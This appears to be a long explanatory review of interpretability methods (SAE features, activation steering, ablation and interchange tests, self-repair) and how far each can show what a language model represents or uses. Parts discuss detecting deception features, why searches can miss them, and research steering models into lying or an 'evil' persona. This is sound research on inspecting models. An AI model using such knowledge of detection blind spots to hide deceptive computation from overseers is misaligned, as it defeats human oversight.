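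Researchers first studied the problem in InceptionV1, an image network in which almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly understandable. The smaller ones used coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things.

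Cammarata also re-examined a well-known circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. The original interpretation was that the network stored the car feature across those neurons so that later neurons could recover it. According to Cammarata, no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons.

For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which treated each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. It estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes much of the remaining untidiness to neurons expanding from one meaning to a related one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy". During training it also began to respond to "diy", and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't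 contain "iy".

This is a sharp change from 2023, when the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model scored 0 for interpretability. Their calculation shows that training can favour neurons shared by several situations, but not that those situations will be unrelated, so it doesn't refute Cammarata. But Cammarata acknowledges that the audit's percentages depend on how much weight it gives to weak activations and on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds strongly to one thing and weakly to several others raises the same false-positive problem as an SAE feature.

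If Cammarata is right, claims about single units would become easier to support in one respect, because neurons are part of the model by construction. Two teams studying the same model would examine the same units, which would not depend on an SAE's seed or size. The teams would still have to show that a neuron detects what it is labelled as detecting and that the behaviour depends on it. A randomised copy of the model would remain a useful control, since random networks have neurons too. Readable neurons also would not guarantee that every concept has its own neuron. A model could represent deception through a combination of many neurons, each with a clear function.

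### When a search finds nothing

A search for a feature can fail for many reasons even when the model has the capability. The SAE may be too small, which may be why some London boroughs had no feature in the SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAE may have split the concept into several features that nobody thought to combine, or more specific features may have absorbed it. An SAE trained with another seed might have found the feature, or the model might use a region of activation space that no single direction describes.

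Repeating a failed search with new SAEs lowers the probability of a capability less than it would if the searches were independent. Suppose that a model has a 20% chance of being capable of deception, that a capable model yields a deception feature in 30% of SAEs, and that an incapable one never does. One failed search lowers the probability of the capability to about 15%, and five independent failures would lower it to about 4%. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that most features recur either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. If 30% of capable models yield the feature in every SAE and the rest never do, the probability stays at about 15% after five failures.

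Methods that make features more stable can make this problem worse. Jedryszek and Crook used a weight penalty that removed about 90% of the features in one SAE. Features that survive such pruning are more likely to recur, but a feature may be missing only because it was pruned. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided some of this trade-off by pooling features from many SAEs and building a new SAE from the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one, though it could still miss any rare concept whose features were all unstable.

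Researchers can make a failed search more informative by measuring how often the same search finds concepts that they know the model has and that are about as rare and abstract as the target. If it finds 95% of those, its failure to find deception is some evidence that the model doesn't represent it. They can also train a linear probe on labelled examples, which doesn't depend on the SAE having a suitable feature. In the first-letter task, probes outperformed the best features from every SAE that Chanin and colleagues compared them with. If a probe fails too, the concept is less likely to be present in a simple form at that layer, but the model may still compute it elsewhere or only under other prompts.

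## What steering with a feature shows

To steer a model, researchers change a feature's strength while the model runs and see how the output changes. This can show that a feature affects the output, but researchers often choose strengths far beyond any the model produces on its own.

### Adding a direction to the residual stream

The basic operation is

r′ = r + αd

Here r is the residual stream at one layer and token position, d is the feature's decoder direction with length one, and α sets the size of the push. A negative α pushes the opposite way. Later layers receive r′ instead of r. Researchers usually add the push at every token position.

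A common variant, called clamping, fixes the feature at a chosen strength s. Templeton and colleagues split r into the SAE's reconstruction and the part that the SAE fails to capture. They set the feature's strength to s in the reconstruction, then add the other part back unchanged. The reconstruction is a weighted sum, so changing one strength from f to s changes the total by (s − f)d. Clamping is therefore the same as adding αd with α = s − f, so α is larger on tokens where the feature was weaker.

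The size of α is meaningful only relative to the length of r. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, used α = 15 in the last layers of Gemma 2 2B, where r has a length of about 70. If d is at right angles to r, the new vector has length √(70² + 15²), or about 72, and points 12 degrees away from the old one. But the researchers added the push at six layers in a row. If nothing in the model cancelled them, the pushes would add up to 90, which is longer than r. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, where r is about 219 long, a single push of 15 would be only 7% of the length of r.

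A feature's *natural range* is the set of strengths it takes on ordinary inputs, without any intervention. If a feature in Gemma ranges from 0 to 8, clamping it to 6 stays within that range. Clamping it to 80, ten times its maximum, adds a vector of length 80 wherever the feature was off, which turns an activation vector of length 70 by about 49 degrees. Even a strength within the range can create an odd state, for example if someone turns on a feature for Arabic script in the middle of a recipe.

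Steering experiments often deliberately set a feature outside its natural range. Templeton and colleagues typically had to do this to get interesting results. They suspect this was necessary because a concept normally activates several related features at once, while steering changes only one. They mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times a feature's maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, the model usually produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) steered features by twice their peak strength in each direction to make the effects easy to judge.

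### The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration

In the best-known example of steering, from May 2024, Templeton and colleagues clamped Claude 3 Sonnet's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum activation. When asked about its physical form, the model then answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" instead of its usual reply that it was an AI model and had no physical form. According to Anthropic, it also mentioned the bridge in reply to almost any question, even when the bridge was irrelevant. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* explains that the altered model was online for 24 hours as a research demo.

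The demonstration showed that this direction controls what Claude writes, and that the effect fits the label. The researchers based the label on text where the feature was active, then tested it on questions where the feature was inactive, so the result confirmed a prediction based on the label under new conditions.

When Anthropic set Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its usual maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge. This shows that the feature can shape behaviour. It isn't evidence of a new capability, because Claude could already talk about the bridge, and claiming to be one isn't success at any useful task. The feature never gets that strong on ordinary text, so the experiment also doesn't show how Claude normally answers questions about the bridge. Anthropic argued that because features shape behaviour in such experiments, they are likely to be a faithful part of how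 the model represents the world and uses those representations. That conclusion also requires the feature to work in much the same way at normal strengths, which the experiment didn't test.

Another feature from the same study is harder to explain as a preference for certain words. It fires on many kinds of errors in code, including misspelled variables and division by zero. When the researchers clamped it to a high value on correct code, Claude predicted an error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on faulty code, Claude predicted what the code would have printed without the bug, and with a slightly different prompt it rewrote the code correctly. The feature's direction is a single list of numbers and doesn't contain the corrected program, so the skill must come from the rest of the model. Steering can therefore sometimes bring out an ability that a model doesn't usually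 display. But the rewriting was sensitive to details of the prompt, so it doesn't show that Claude could reliably fix bugs this way.

### How well steering works

Steering demonstrations are usually chosen because they worked. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering more systematically, with 500 concepts at each of four sites in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from the labels of public SAE features. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer.

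A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a single low rating lowers it sharply. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on five instructions and scored it on five others.

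They also measured how well each method detects concepts in text. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random passage with the concept scores higher than a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
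| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Telling the model to include the concept worked far better than steering with an SAE feature. Steering with a difference in means (the average activation on text with the concept minus the average on text without it) also worked better, but by a smaller margin. The table also shows that detection and steering are only loosely connected. Choosing SAE features that detected the concept better raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse, and linear probes were among the best at detection and the worst at steering.

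These results are partly due to poor labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched SAE features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, such as "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches from each forum and chose a steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, had done in AxBench, though less well than prompting. They also checked that amplifying a feature promoted suitable tokens, but omitting this check made only a modest difference. Features selected only for what they detect can therefore steer as their labels predict, at least when the match is good.

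In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 90 whole SAEs that they had trained on three models. They scored each SAE on interpretability, measured by how well descriptions of its features predicted where they fired, and on steering. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298. If there are no ties, the SAE with the more interpretable features was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. The researchers then kept only features whose amplification strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token. This more than doubled the average steering score in two of the models and doubled it in the third, but the correlation fell to 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

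This doesn't contradict Jørgensen and Hansen, because an SAE with a high average score can still have many features that steer badly. But it means a good label score is little reason to expect a feature to steer well. A failure to steer is also weak evidence against a label, since many accurately labelled features probably fail.

Prompting's advantage over feature steering matters less when judging evidence of a capability than when choosing how to control a model. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, so prompts should work well. A feature that steers less effectively than a prompt can still be evidence about the model's internal computation, as long as steering with it doesn't make the model compute in a way it otherwise never would.

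### How a strong push can mislead

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost surely puts a model into a state that no prompt could produce. A model with a limited context window has a finite number of possible prompts, and each produces one point in activation space at a given layer and position. Steering has probability zero of landing exactly on one of those points. Someone could design a steering vector to match another prompt's state at one token, but the two states would almost surely differ at the next token.

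The proof covers small pushes as well as large ones, so it can't by itself show that steering is misleading. A state slightly different from a natural one might lead to exactly the same output. Whether steering is misleading depends on how far it takes the model from its natural states and whether the difference affects the computation.

Mishra and colleagues studied the distance in three small models, using steering directions for refusal and for an "evil" persona. Their algorithm searches the vocabulary for a token that produces the given activation, then moves to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but failed at the first token on steered ones. The tokens that came closest usually spelled out the original prompt, which produced an ordinary, unsteered answer.

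They also tried to get the effect of steering by prompting, putting up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before a new harmful request. With 32 or more examples, Llama 3.2 1B often complied, much as it did when steered, but its activations were further from the steered ones than they had been with no examples. So an experimenter who steers a model into lying has found one way to make it lie, but what happens inside the model may differ from what happens when it lies in response to a prompt.

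A strong push can also activate parts of the network that are normally silent. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls these *hidden pathways*. Suppose a feature's strength ranges from 0 to 8 on ordinary text, and a later neuron outputs ReLU(strength − 10), which is always zero in that range. If a researcher clamps the feature to 80, the neuron outputs 70, and any change this makes to the answer will look like an effect of the feature. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the model uses the feature this way on ordinary text.

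Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in pretrained models. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behaved as before, and Liu knew which interventions depended on them. One method tested, distributed alignment search, trains a direction until intervening on it produces the expected answer. On a task about gender, 81–100% of its successes came mainly through the planted pathways when those pathways involved individual units that were active outside their usual range. This figure doesn't apply to SAE features, because an SAE doesn't train its directions to change answers. But researchers who try many features and strengths and keep whichever changes the answer most are doing a milder version of the same search.

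A third possibility is that steering merely makes certain words more likely. Suppose that each unit of α raises the score of the token "secret" by 0.2, and that the token starts with a probability of 1%. Setting α to 15 raises the score by 3, which multiplies the token's odds by e³, or about 20, and brings its probability to 17%. Setting α to 30 brings it to 80%. Once "secret" appears, the model will tend to continue with a story about secrets. A "deception" feature could produce sinister-sounding text in this way without making the model better at misleading anyone.

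The earlier test with the guard and the key can help rule this out, because extra talk of secrets and tricks wouldn't make the model switch to a new false location when the evaluator moves the key.

### The controls a steering experiment needs

The simplest control is to push the model equally hard in random directions. Galeone and colleagues did this with Gemma 2 2B, which always wrapped JSON data in the marks used to display code. They subtracted the model's stored vector for the code marks from its vector for an opening brace, then steered with the result. This removed the marks from every answer, while none of 100 random directions of the same length had any effect. If 3% of random directions worked, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 100 tries.

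Random directions are a weak control, however. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's residual stream, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given direction that later layers respond to. Steering with an unrelated but genuine feature is a harder test. Galeone and colleagues did something similar with ten directions made from irrelevant pairs of tokens, and none of those removed the marks either.

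Researchers should also try several strengths, including some in the natural range, and report all the results. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which the same strength was too weak for some inputs and too strong for others. In the JSON experiment, the marks appeared in every answer when α was below 2.5 and in none when it was above 3.5. A single test at 2 would have suggested that the direction did nothing. A hidden pathway is a more plausible explanation for an effect that appears only at ten times the feature's normal maximum than for one that begins at ordinary strengths.

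Tests on unrelated tasks show whether steering has damaged the model in general. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering made models worse at following instructions with every method they used, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a kind of controlled damage. If a model steered with a "deception" feature gives the wrong location for a key but can no longer add two numbers or name the capital of France, the wrong location may just be a mistake rather than deception.

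Steering can also damage only one part of the prompt. Danilov and colleagues found four features in Gemma 3 4B that made the model stop playing an assigned character and comment on the task as an AI assistant. Steering might have corrupted the instruction to play the character, so they repeated the test in longer conversations where the model had already replied in character. Three of the four features still made the model respond as an assistant, so a corrupted instruction probably doesn't explain those three. Each feature needs its own check, because similar-looking features can steer the model differently.

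### A detector that does not steer

Galeone and colleagues also studied the opposite case, a direction that detects something perfectly but doesn't control the related behaviour. They tested Gemma 2 2B with 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real things. A linear probe distinguished the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards, yet Gemma made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

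If the model simply failed to act on this information, strengthening it might make the model refuse. The researchers tried several ways to do that:

- Adding the difference between the average activations for invented and real things made Gemma refuse *less* often, although this direction also separated the groups perfectly.
- Amplifying an SAE feature by up to 50 times did not change how often Gemma refused, and cost it two correct answers about real things. The feature had fired on 88% of the invented things and none of the real ones.
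- A direction built from cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%, without causing any refusals of real questions.

A feature can detect something perfectly and still fail to control the model's behavior. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for invented things and 0 for real ones, and later layers produce a refusal only if the second is above 1. Changing the first number therefore has no effect on refusal.

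In Gemma, the direction built from cautious words had a cosine of only 0.12 (an angle of about 83 degrees) with one built from words typical of refusals. The researchers tested whether this angle could predict if a detector will steer, and rejected the idea. Two directions that both detected invented things almost perfectly were nearly at right angles to each other, so there is no single "detection direction" to measure from.

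They had more success after rotating the cautious-word direction 15 degrees towards refusal. On new questions about less obviously invented things, such as a treaty that never existed, refusals rose from 13% to 60%, and the model mistakenly refused only one of 55 questions about real things. It is unclear how much the rotation helped, because they did not test the unrotated direction on the same questions, and in an earlier comparison on 20 invented things, the rotated direction produced just one more refusal than the unrotated one.

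Two other explanations weaken the conclusion that Gemma has information about which things are invented but can't use it. First, the detectors may partly respond to unfamiliar spelling, because the lengths of the input token vectors alone identified invented names with 83% accuracy. Galeone and colleagues reply that the model also distinguished obscure real things from common ones. Second, the SAE feature was in layer 22 of 26, leaving few later layers for steering to affect. Danilov and colleagues excluded layer 29 of a 34-layer model because steering there had little effect. The SAE result would be more convincing if steering with a feature in an earlier layer had also failed.

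### What steering can rule out

Steering's main advantage is that it rules out pure correlation. If researchers hold the prompt fixed and change only the feature, nothing in the prompt can explain a difference in the answers. Jørgensen and Hansen add that researchers can use steering to check whether a label only reflects quirks of the dataset used to choose it.

Steering can also detect effects that ablation misses. Ablating a feature does nothing on prompts where it is already at zero, and it may do nothing when the model has a backup. Suppose two features, a and b, both signal that the model should mislead someone, and later layers respond to whichever is stronger. When both are at 1, setting a to 0 changes nothing because b is still at 1, so an experimenter who relied on ablation would wrongly conclude that a did not matter. Steering would reveal that later layers respond to a, because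 setting it to 1 when both are at 0 produces the full effect.

In this example, a strength of 1 is within the feature's natural range, so the result is also evidence about the model's ordinary behaviour. Many real experiments have shown an effect only at much higher strengths. Such effects can be much larger than the feature's ordinary contribution. For example, steering with some features that track whether a model recognises a name changes its answers strongly, but those features contribute little to the answers at natural strengths.

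## Whether the model itself uses the feature

Steering shows that a model's answers can respond to a feature, but not that the model relies on the feature when nobody intervenes. Testing that requires changing the feature by about as much as it varies naturally. Che and Li (2026) ran such tests in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* on two published features that respond to whether a model recognises a name. Both had looked convincing because they separated familiar names from unfamiliar ones and steering with them changed how the model answered.

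### Four edits to one pair of questions

Suppose a model answers when asked who directed the famous movie *12 Angry Men*, but replies that it doesn't know when asked who directed *20 Angry Men*, which doesn't exist. Che and Li call the second reply *abstention*. This covers any response that gives no real answer because the model declines, expresses uncertainty, claims to be unable to answer or rejects the premise.

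Suppose also that a feature for unknown things has a strength of 2 at the end of the real title and 7 at the end of the invented one. A researcher can rerun the model and change only this feature, in four ways:

- *Ablation* sets the feature to zero on the question about the invented film. If the model now names a director, its abstention depended on the feature.
- *Installation* sets the feature to 7 on the question about the real film. If the model now abstains, the higher value was enough to bring the behaviour with it.
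- *Removal* sets the feature to 2 on the question about the invented film. If the model still abstains, it didn't need the higher value.
- *Rescue* has two steps. The researcher edits an earlier layer on the question about the invented film, so that the feature weakens and the model names a director. The researcher then leaves that edit in place and sets the feature back to 7. If the model abstains again, the earlier edit seems to have worked through the feature.

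Installation and removal are the two halves of an *interchange*, which swaps the feature's values between two real inputs.

Ablation is simpler, but zero can be an odd value. In this example the feature is at 2 even for the famous film, so setting it to zero removes more than the difference between the two questions. Some researchers use the feature's average value instead. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer copying activations from a matched input because it controls what changes. The activations for "The Colosseum is in" contain information about the landmark, the language of the sentence and that it concerns a location, and an ablation might disturb any of these. Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark.

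### Sufficiency and use

A single pair of questions could give a misleading result, so researchers average over many. Let c₀ stand for the questions about known things and c₁ for the matched questions about unknown things, with Z₀ and Z₁ as the feature's natural values on them. Y(c, Z) is the share of questions c on which the model abstains when the feature has the value Z. The *natural contrast* is the difference in abstention without any edit:

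natural contrast = Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)

Installation and removal each account for some fraction of it:

installation = [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / natural contrast

removal = [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / natural contrast

For rescue, let Y_U be the abstention rate after the earlier edit alone, and Y_R the rate after the researcher also restores the feature. The score is the fraction of the edit's effect that restoring the feature reverses:

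rescue = [Y_R − Y_U] / [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y_U]

For example, suppose a model abstains on 30% of the known questions and 70% of the unknown ones, a contrast of 40 points. If installing the feature raises abstention on known questions from 30% to 50%, the installation score is 20/40, or 0.5. If removing it lowers abstention on unknown questions from 70% to 60%, the removal score is 10/40, or 0.25. If an earlier edit lowers abstention on unknown questions from 70% to 40% and restoring the feature brings it back to 55%, the rescue score is 15/30, or 0.5.

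Che and Li use the installation score to measure *sufficiency*, meaning how much of the behaviour the feature's natural value can produce. They measure *use*, meaning how much the model depends on the feature, with the larger of the removal and rescue scores. Counting rescue as a measure of use is debatable, because Heimersheim and Nanda treat restoring a value as a test of what is sufficient to bring a behaviour back. But rescue, unlike installation, also tests whether an effect that began in an earlier layer passes through the feature.

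### The entity features

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found the two features in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They asked Gemma 2 2B about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted each one as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched public SAEs for features that were active much more often on one group than the other in all four categories. The best feature for unknown entities fired on "Michael Joordan" and the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

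Steering the chat version of the model with this feature made it refuse almost every question about unknown things. The added vector had about twice the norm of the residual stream. Steering also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the model, including parts that look up facts about it. This suggests how the feature might prevent an answer, but this evidence also comes from steering.

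Ferrando and colleagues also changed every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the feature's direction. Refusals fell sharply, and they concluded that the direction plays a crucial role in the model's refusal of such questions.

Che and Li first confirmed the earlier results. On 800 entities not used to select the features, the known-entity feature separated known from unknown entities with an average AUROC of 0.87, and the unknown-entity feature did so with 0.75. Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised abstention on 400 questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%, with increases of 42 to 52 points across all four entity types. The abstention rates depend partly on the counting method. The original method, which searches replies for typical abstention phrases, would have put the steered rate at 92%. The 79% figure comes from a language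 model that judged the meaning of each reply and agreed well with human annotators.

Steering pushed the feature far outside its natural range. At the end of the name, it raised the feature's typical value from about 5 to about 118, while the highest value on any of 400 unedited questions was 31.7. The feature's value differed by only 4.6 on average between matched questions about known and unknown things, so the increase was about 25 times the difference that the feature was supposed to explain.

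Che and Li took 400 new questions about unknown things and changed the feature only at the last token of the name, to isolate the effect of the feature's strength. They tried 15.5, a high natural value above about 95% of values in an earlier sample, and 117.8, the value that steering reached.

| Feature value | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.0% |
| 15.5 (high but natural) | 38.5% |
| 117.8 (reached by steering) | 49.0% |

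The natural value changed abstention by 1.5 points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2), so the true effect could be zero. The extreme value had a clear effect of 12 points. That is much smaller than the 46 points from the published steering, probably because the published method also steers at every later token in the prompt. The fairest comparison is therefore between 1.5 and 12 points.

The interchange test used 148 matched pairs. Without edits, the model abstained on 45 questions about known entities and 86 about unknown ones, a difference of 41. Installing the unknown-entity feature's higher values added a net 5 abstentions, a score of 0.12 (5/41). Removing them subtracted a net 3, a score of 0.07. The known-entity feature scored 0.05 for installation and 0.20 for removal.

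None of the four effects was clearly different from zero, but the sample was too small to show that the features do nothing. The interval for installing the unknown-entity feature runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the feature could account for as much as a third of the contrast, but very probably not most of it. Che and Li did not test rescue for either feature, so the model might use them more than the removal scores suggest.

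A second experiment supports the negative result for the known-entity feature. On 500 pairs of names, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used a thing's common name than when they used a rare one, such as "BFP4F" for the video game *Battlefield Play4Free*. Copying the whole residual stream from the last token of the common name to the last token of the rare one raised accuracy by 10.6 points. Copying only the known-entity feature lowered it by 0.2 points. The information that helps Gemma answer is therefore present at that token, but this feature doesn't carry a measurable part of it.

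Edits this small can also have a large effect in Gemma, depending on what they change. Che and Li fitted a direction to the difference between prompts that told the model to answer and prompts that told it to refuse. Setting the activation along that direction to its average on the refusal prompts, at only one layer and one token, raised refusals by 29 points.

Gemma has at least some ability to tell known things from unknown ones, since it abstained almost twice as often on the unknown things. But the experiments weaken the claim that it uses these features to do so. Citing the steering result as evidence for that mechanism means relying on a state that Gemma doesn't enter on ordinary questions.

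### Features and directions that do better

Che and Li applied the same tests to a set of 147 SAE features from across all six layers of Pythia-70M. Marks and colleagues had identified these features as helping the model match verbs to their subjects, as in "the nurse is" and "the nurses are". Che and Li also tested two directions that separate known from unknown things, one in Gemma and one in Llama 3.1 8B. Each direction is a difference in means, so it doesn't depend on an SAE.

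| What they tested | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement feature set, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | not tested |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | not tested |

For the agreement features, the behaviour measured is the singular verb's score minus the plural verb's. This difference averaged 4.10 after singular subjects and −3.21 after plural subjects, a gap of 7.32. When the researchers set the features after a plural subject to the values they have after a singular one, the average difference rose to 3.71, and the model preferred the singular verb in 229 of 232 cases. The test nouns had not been used to identify the features, and changing random sets of equally active features moved the difference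 by less than 0.7.

This is good evidence that the set as a whole matters for agreement, but it is little evidence about any single feature in it. The set also has an advantage over the entity features, because one of its six sites is the output of the last layer at the position where the model chooses the verb. Copying the entire state from there would reproduce the natural contrast exactly, since nothing else affects the choice. The features at that site only have to capture the part of the state that favours one verb, whereas a feature in a middle layer also has to influence the layers after it.

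The Llama direction is nearly sufficient, but removing it hardly changes anything. The Gemma direction shows the reverse pattern. Heimersheim and Nanda use two simple circuits to explain how this can happen.

In an *or* circuit, feature B is a backup for feature A, as in the earlier example about steering and ablation. Installing A makes the model abstain (a score of 1), removing A has no effect (0), and restoring A after an earlier edit has turned both features off brings the abstention back (1). In an *and* circuit, the model abstains only if A and B are both active. Installing A alone does nothing (0), removing A stops the abstention (1), and restoring only A after both have been turned off does not bring the abstention back (0).

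The Gemma direction looks roughly like part of an *and* circuit. The Llama direction's installation and removal results fit an *or* circuit, but its rescue score of 0.26 is much too low for one, so redundancy can only partly explain the Llama results.

Neither circuit explains why the unknown-entity feature scored low on both installation and removal. A simple possibility is that many parts of the model each contribute a little, and this feature is a minor one. If ten features contributed equally and their effects added up, each would score 0.1 on both tests. The data are compatible with this explanation but don't establish it.

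### How researchers write a value into the model

An instruction such as "set the feature to 7" doesn't fully specify an edit. The SAE's encoder computes the feature's strength from the residual stream, but an intervention has to change the residual stream, and many different changes would produce a strength of 7.

For example, suppose the activations on two questions differ by (0.6, 0.8). The encoder's output depends only on the first number, and later layers respond only to the second. Adding (0.6, 0.8) to the first question's activation gives the feature its new value and reproduces the behaviour, but adding (0.6, 0) gives the feature the same value and doesn't change the behaviour.

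Che and Li compared two ways of writing the agreement features. Clamping works through the decoder directions, while the second method searches for a change to the residual stream that makes the encoder output almost exactly the requested values. The second method matched those values far more closely but reproduced less of the behaviour. It scored 0.80 on installation and 0.56 on rescue, compared with 0.95 and 0.88 for clamping. Removal scores were about the same, at 0.98 and 0.95. Both methods nearly always produced the right verb, so they differed mainly in how strongly the model preferred it.

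The choice also affects single features. Adding one unit of the unknown-entity feature's decoder direction raises the encoder's reading by only about 0.28, because the encoder and decoder use different vectors. Raising the reading by 4.6, the average difference between unknown and known entities, therefore takes about 16 units. Che and Li corrected for this in the interchange tests on the two entity features, where they would otherwise have added only 4.6 units. Because of this correction, too small an addition is unlikely to explain the low scores.

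The effect of an edit also depends on where researchers make it. Setting the refusal direction to zero at one layer and one token lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. This may also explain why Ferrando and colleagues found a large effect when they changed all the weights, while removing the same feature's value at one token did little. The model may use the direction at other tokens or in other layers, or changing every weight may have removed other information that lies partly along the same direction. The tests at one token don't rule out either explanation, so their result applies only to the feature at that token, not to its direction everywhere in the model.

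### Self-repair and redundant copies

A low removal score can also mean that the rest of the model made up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters as it recalled facts, such as which sport an athlete played. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output from other prompts. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, later layers changed their contributions and made up for about 70% of the loss. Developers had not randomly switched off parts of this model during training, which had been a common guess at why models learn to compensate.

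In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect in several families of models on ordinary text when they removed individual attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, and the model predicted a token better without the head.

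Some of this repair happens without a backup mechanism. Before a model computes its final scores, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges what is left. Suppose the correct token has a score of 20, of which one head contributes 0.5. If removing that head causes the rescaling to enlarge everything else by 2%, the score becomes 19.5 × 1.02, or 19.89, and the measured loss is 0.11 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of the repair they measured. They also found that setting a head's output to zero can distort the scale especially strongly, which is another reason to prefer natural values.

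A simple ablation can be misleading, as a well-studied example in GPT-2 shows. When the model reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help it produce "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the right name normally scores 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head separately.

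Backup heads are hard to find because they may do nothing until the main heads fail. Gong and colleagues therefore measured the effect of removing each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the three main heads. They ranked candidates by how much the effect grew. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the ranking was no better than chance at finding the backups.

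Redundant copies, such as feature B in the *or* circuit, cause a similar problem even when no repair occurs. A language model could also store a concept in several layers or at several tokens, so removing it from one place would leave the other copies intact.

In both cases, removal underestimates how much the model normally relies on a feature, so a low score is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. A high score is stronger evidence that it does, because the behaviour changed despite any backups. The studies of self-repair removed heads and layers, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether self-repair also happens with features. Suppressing features may also leave the model other routes to the same behaviour. According to Che and Li, Cui and colleagues found in 2026 that behaviour suppressed through SAE features can return while those features stay suppressed.

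### Dormant pathways

Interchange can also make a feature look more important than it is. Steering activates the hidden pathways described earlier when it pushes a feature beyond its natural range. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that copying a natural value along one direction can activate them too.

One example is a tiny network that outputs whatever number it receives. It turns an input x into three units with the values (x, 0, x), then adds twice the second unit to the third to get the output. The output comes entirely from the third unit, because the first has no connection to the output and the second is always zero.

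Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1, which gives unit values of (1, 0, 1), and on 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). The researcher then copies the second run's value into the first run, but only along the direction in which the first two units increase together. This changes their sum from 1 to 5 and leaves their difference at 1. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The edit moved information from the first unit into the second, which is never active in normal use. The result makes this direction seem to carry the input. Removing the direction would work equally well, so the direction would score 1 on both tests although the network doesn't use it.

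Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 when the model had to choose between two names. They trained a direction inside an MLP layer so that copying activations along it would change the model's choice. Copying along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average, but copying the whole layer's activations increased it by 8%. Earlier research had also found that this layer did little for the task.

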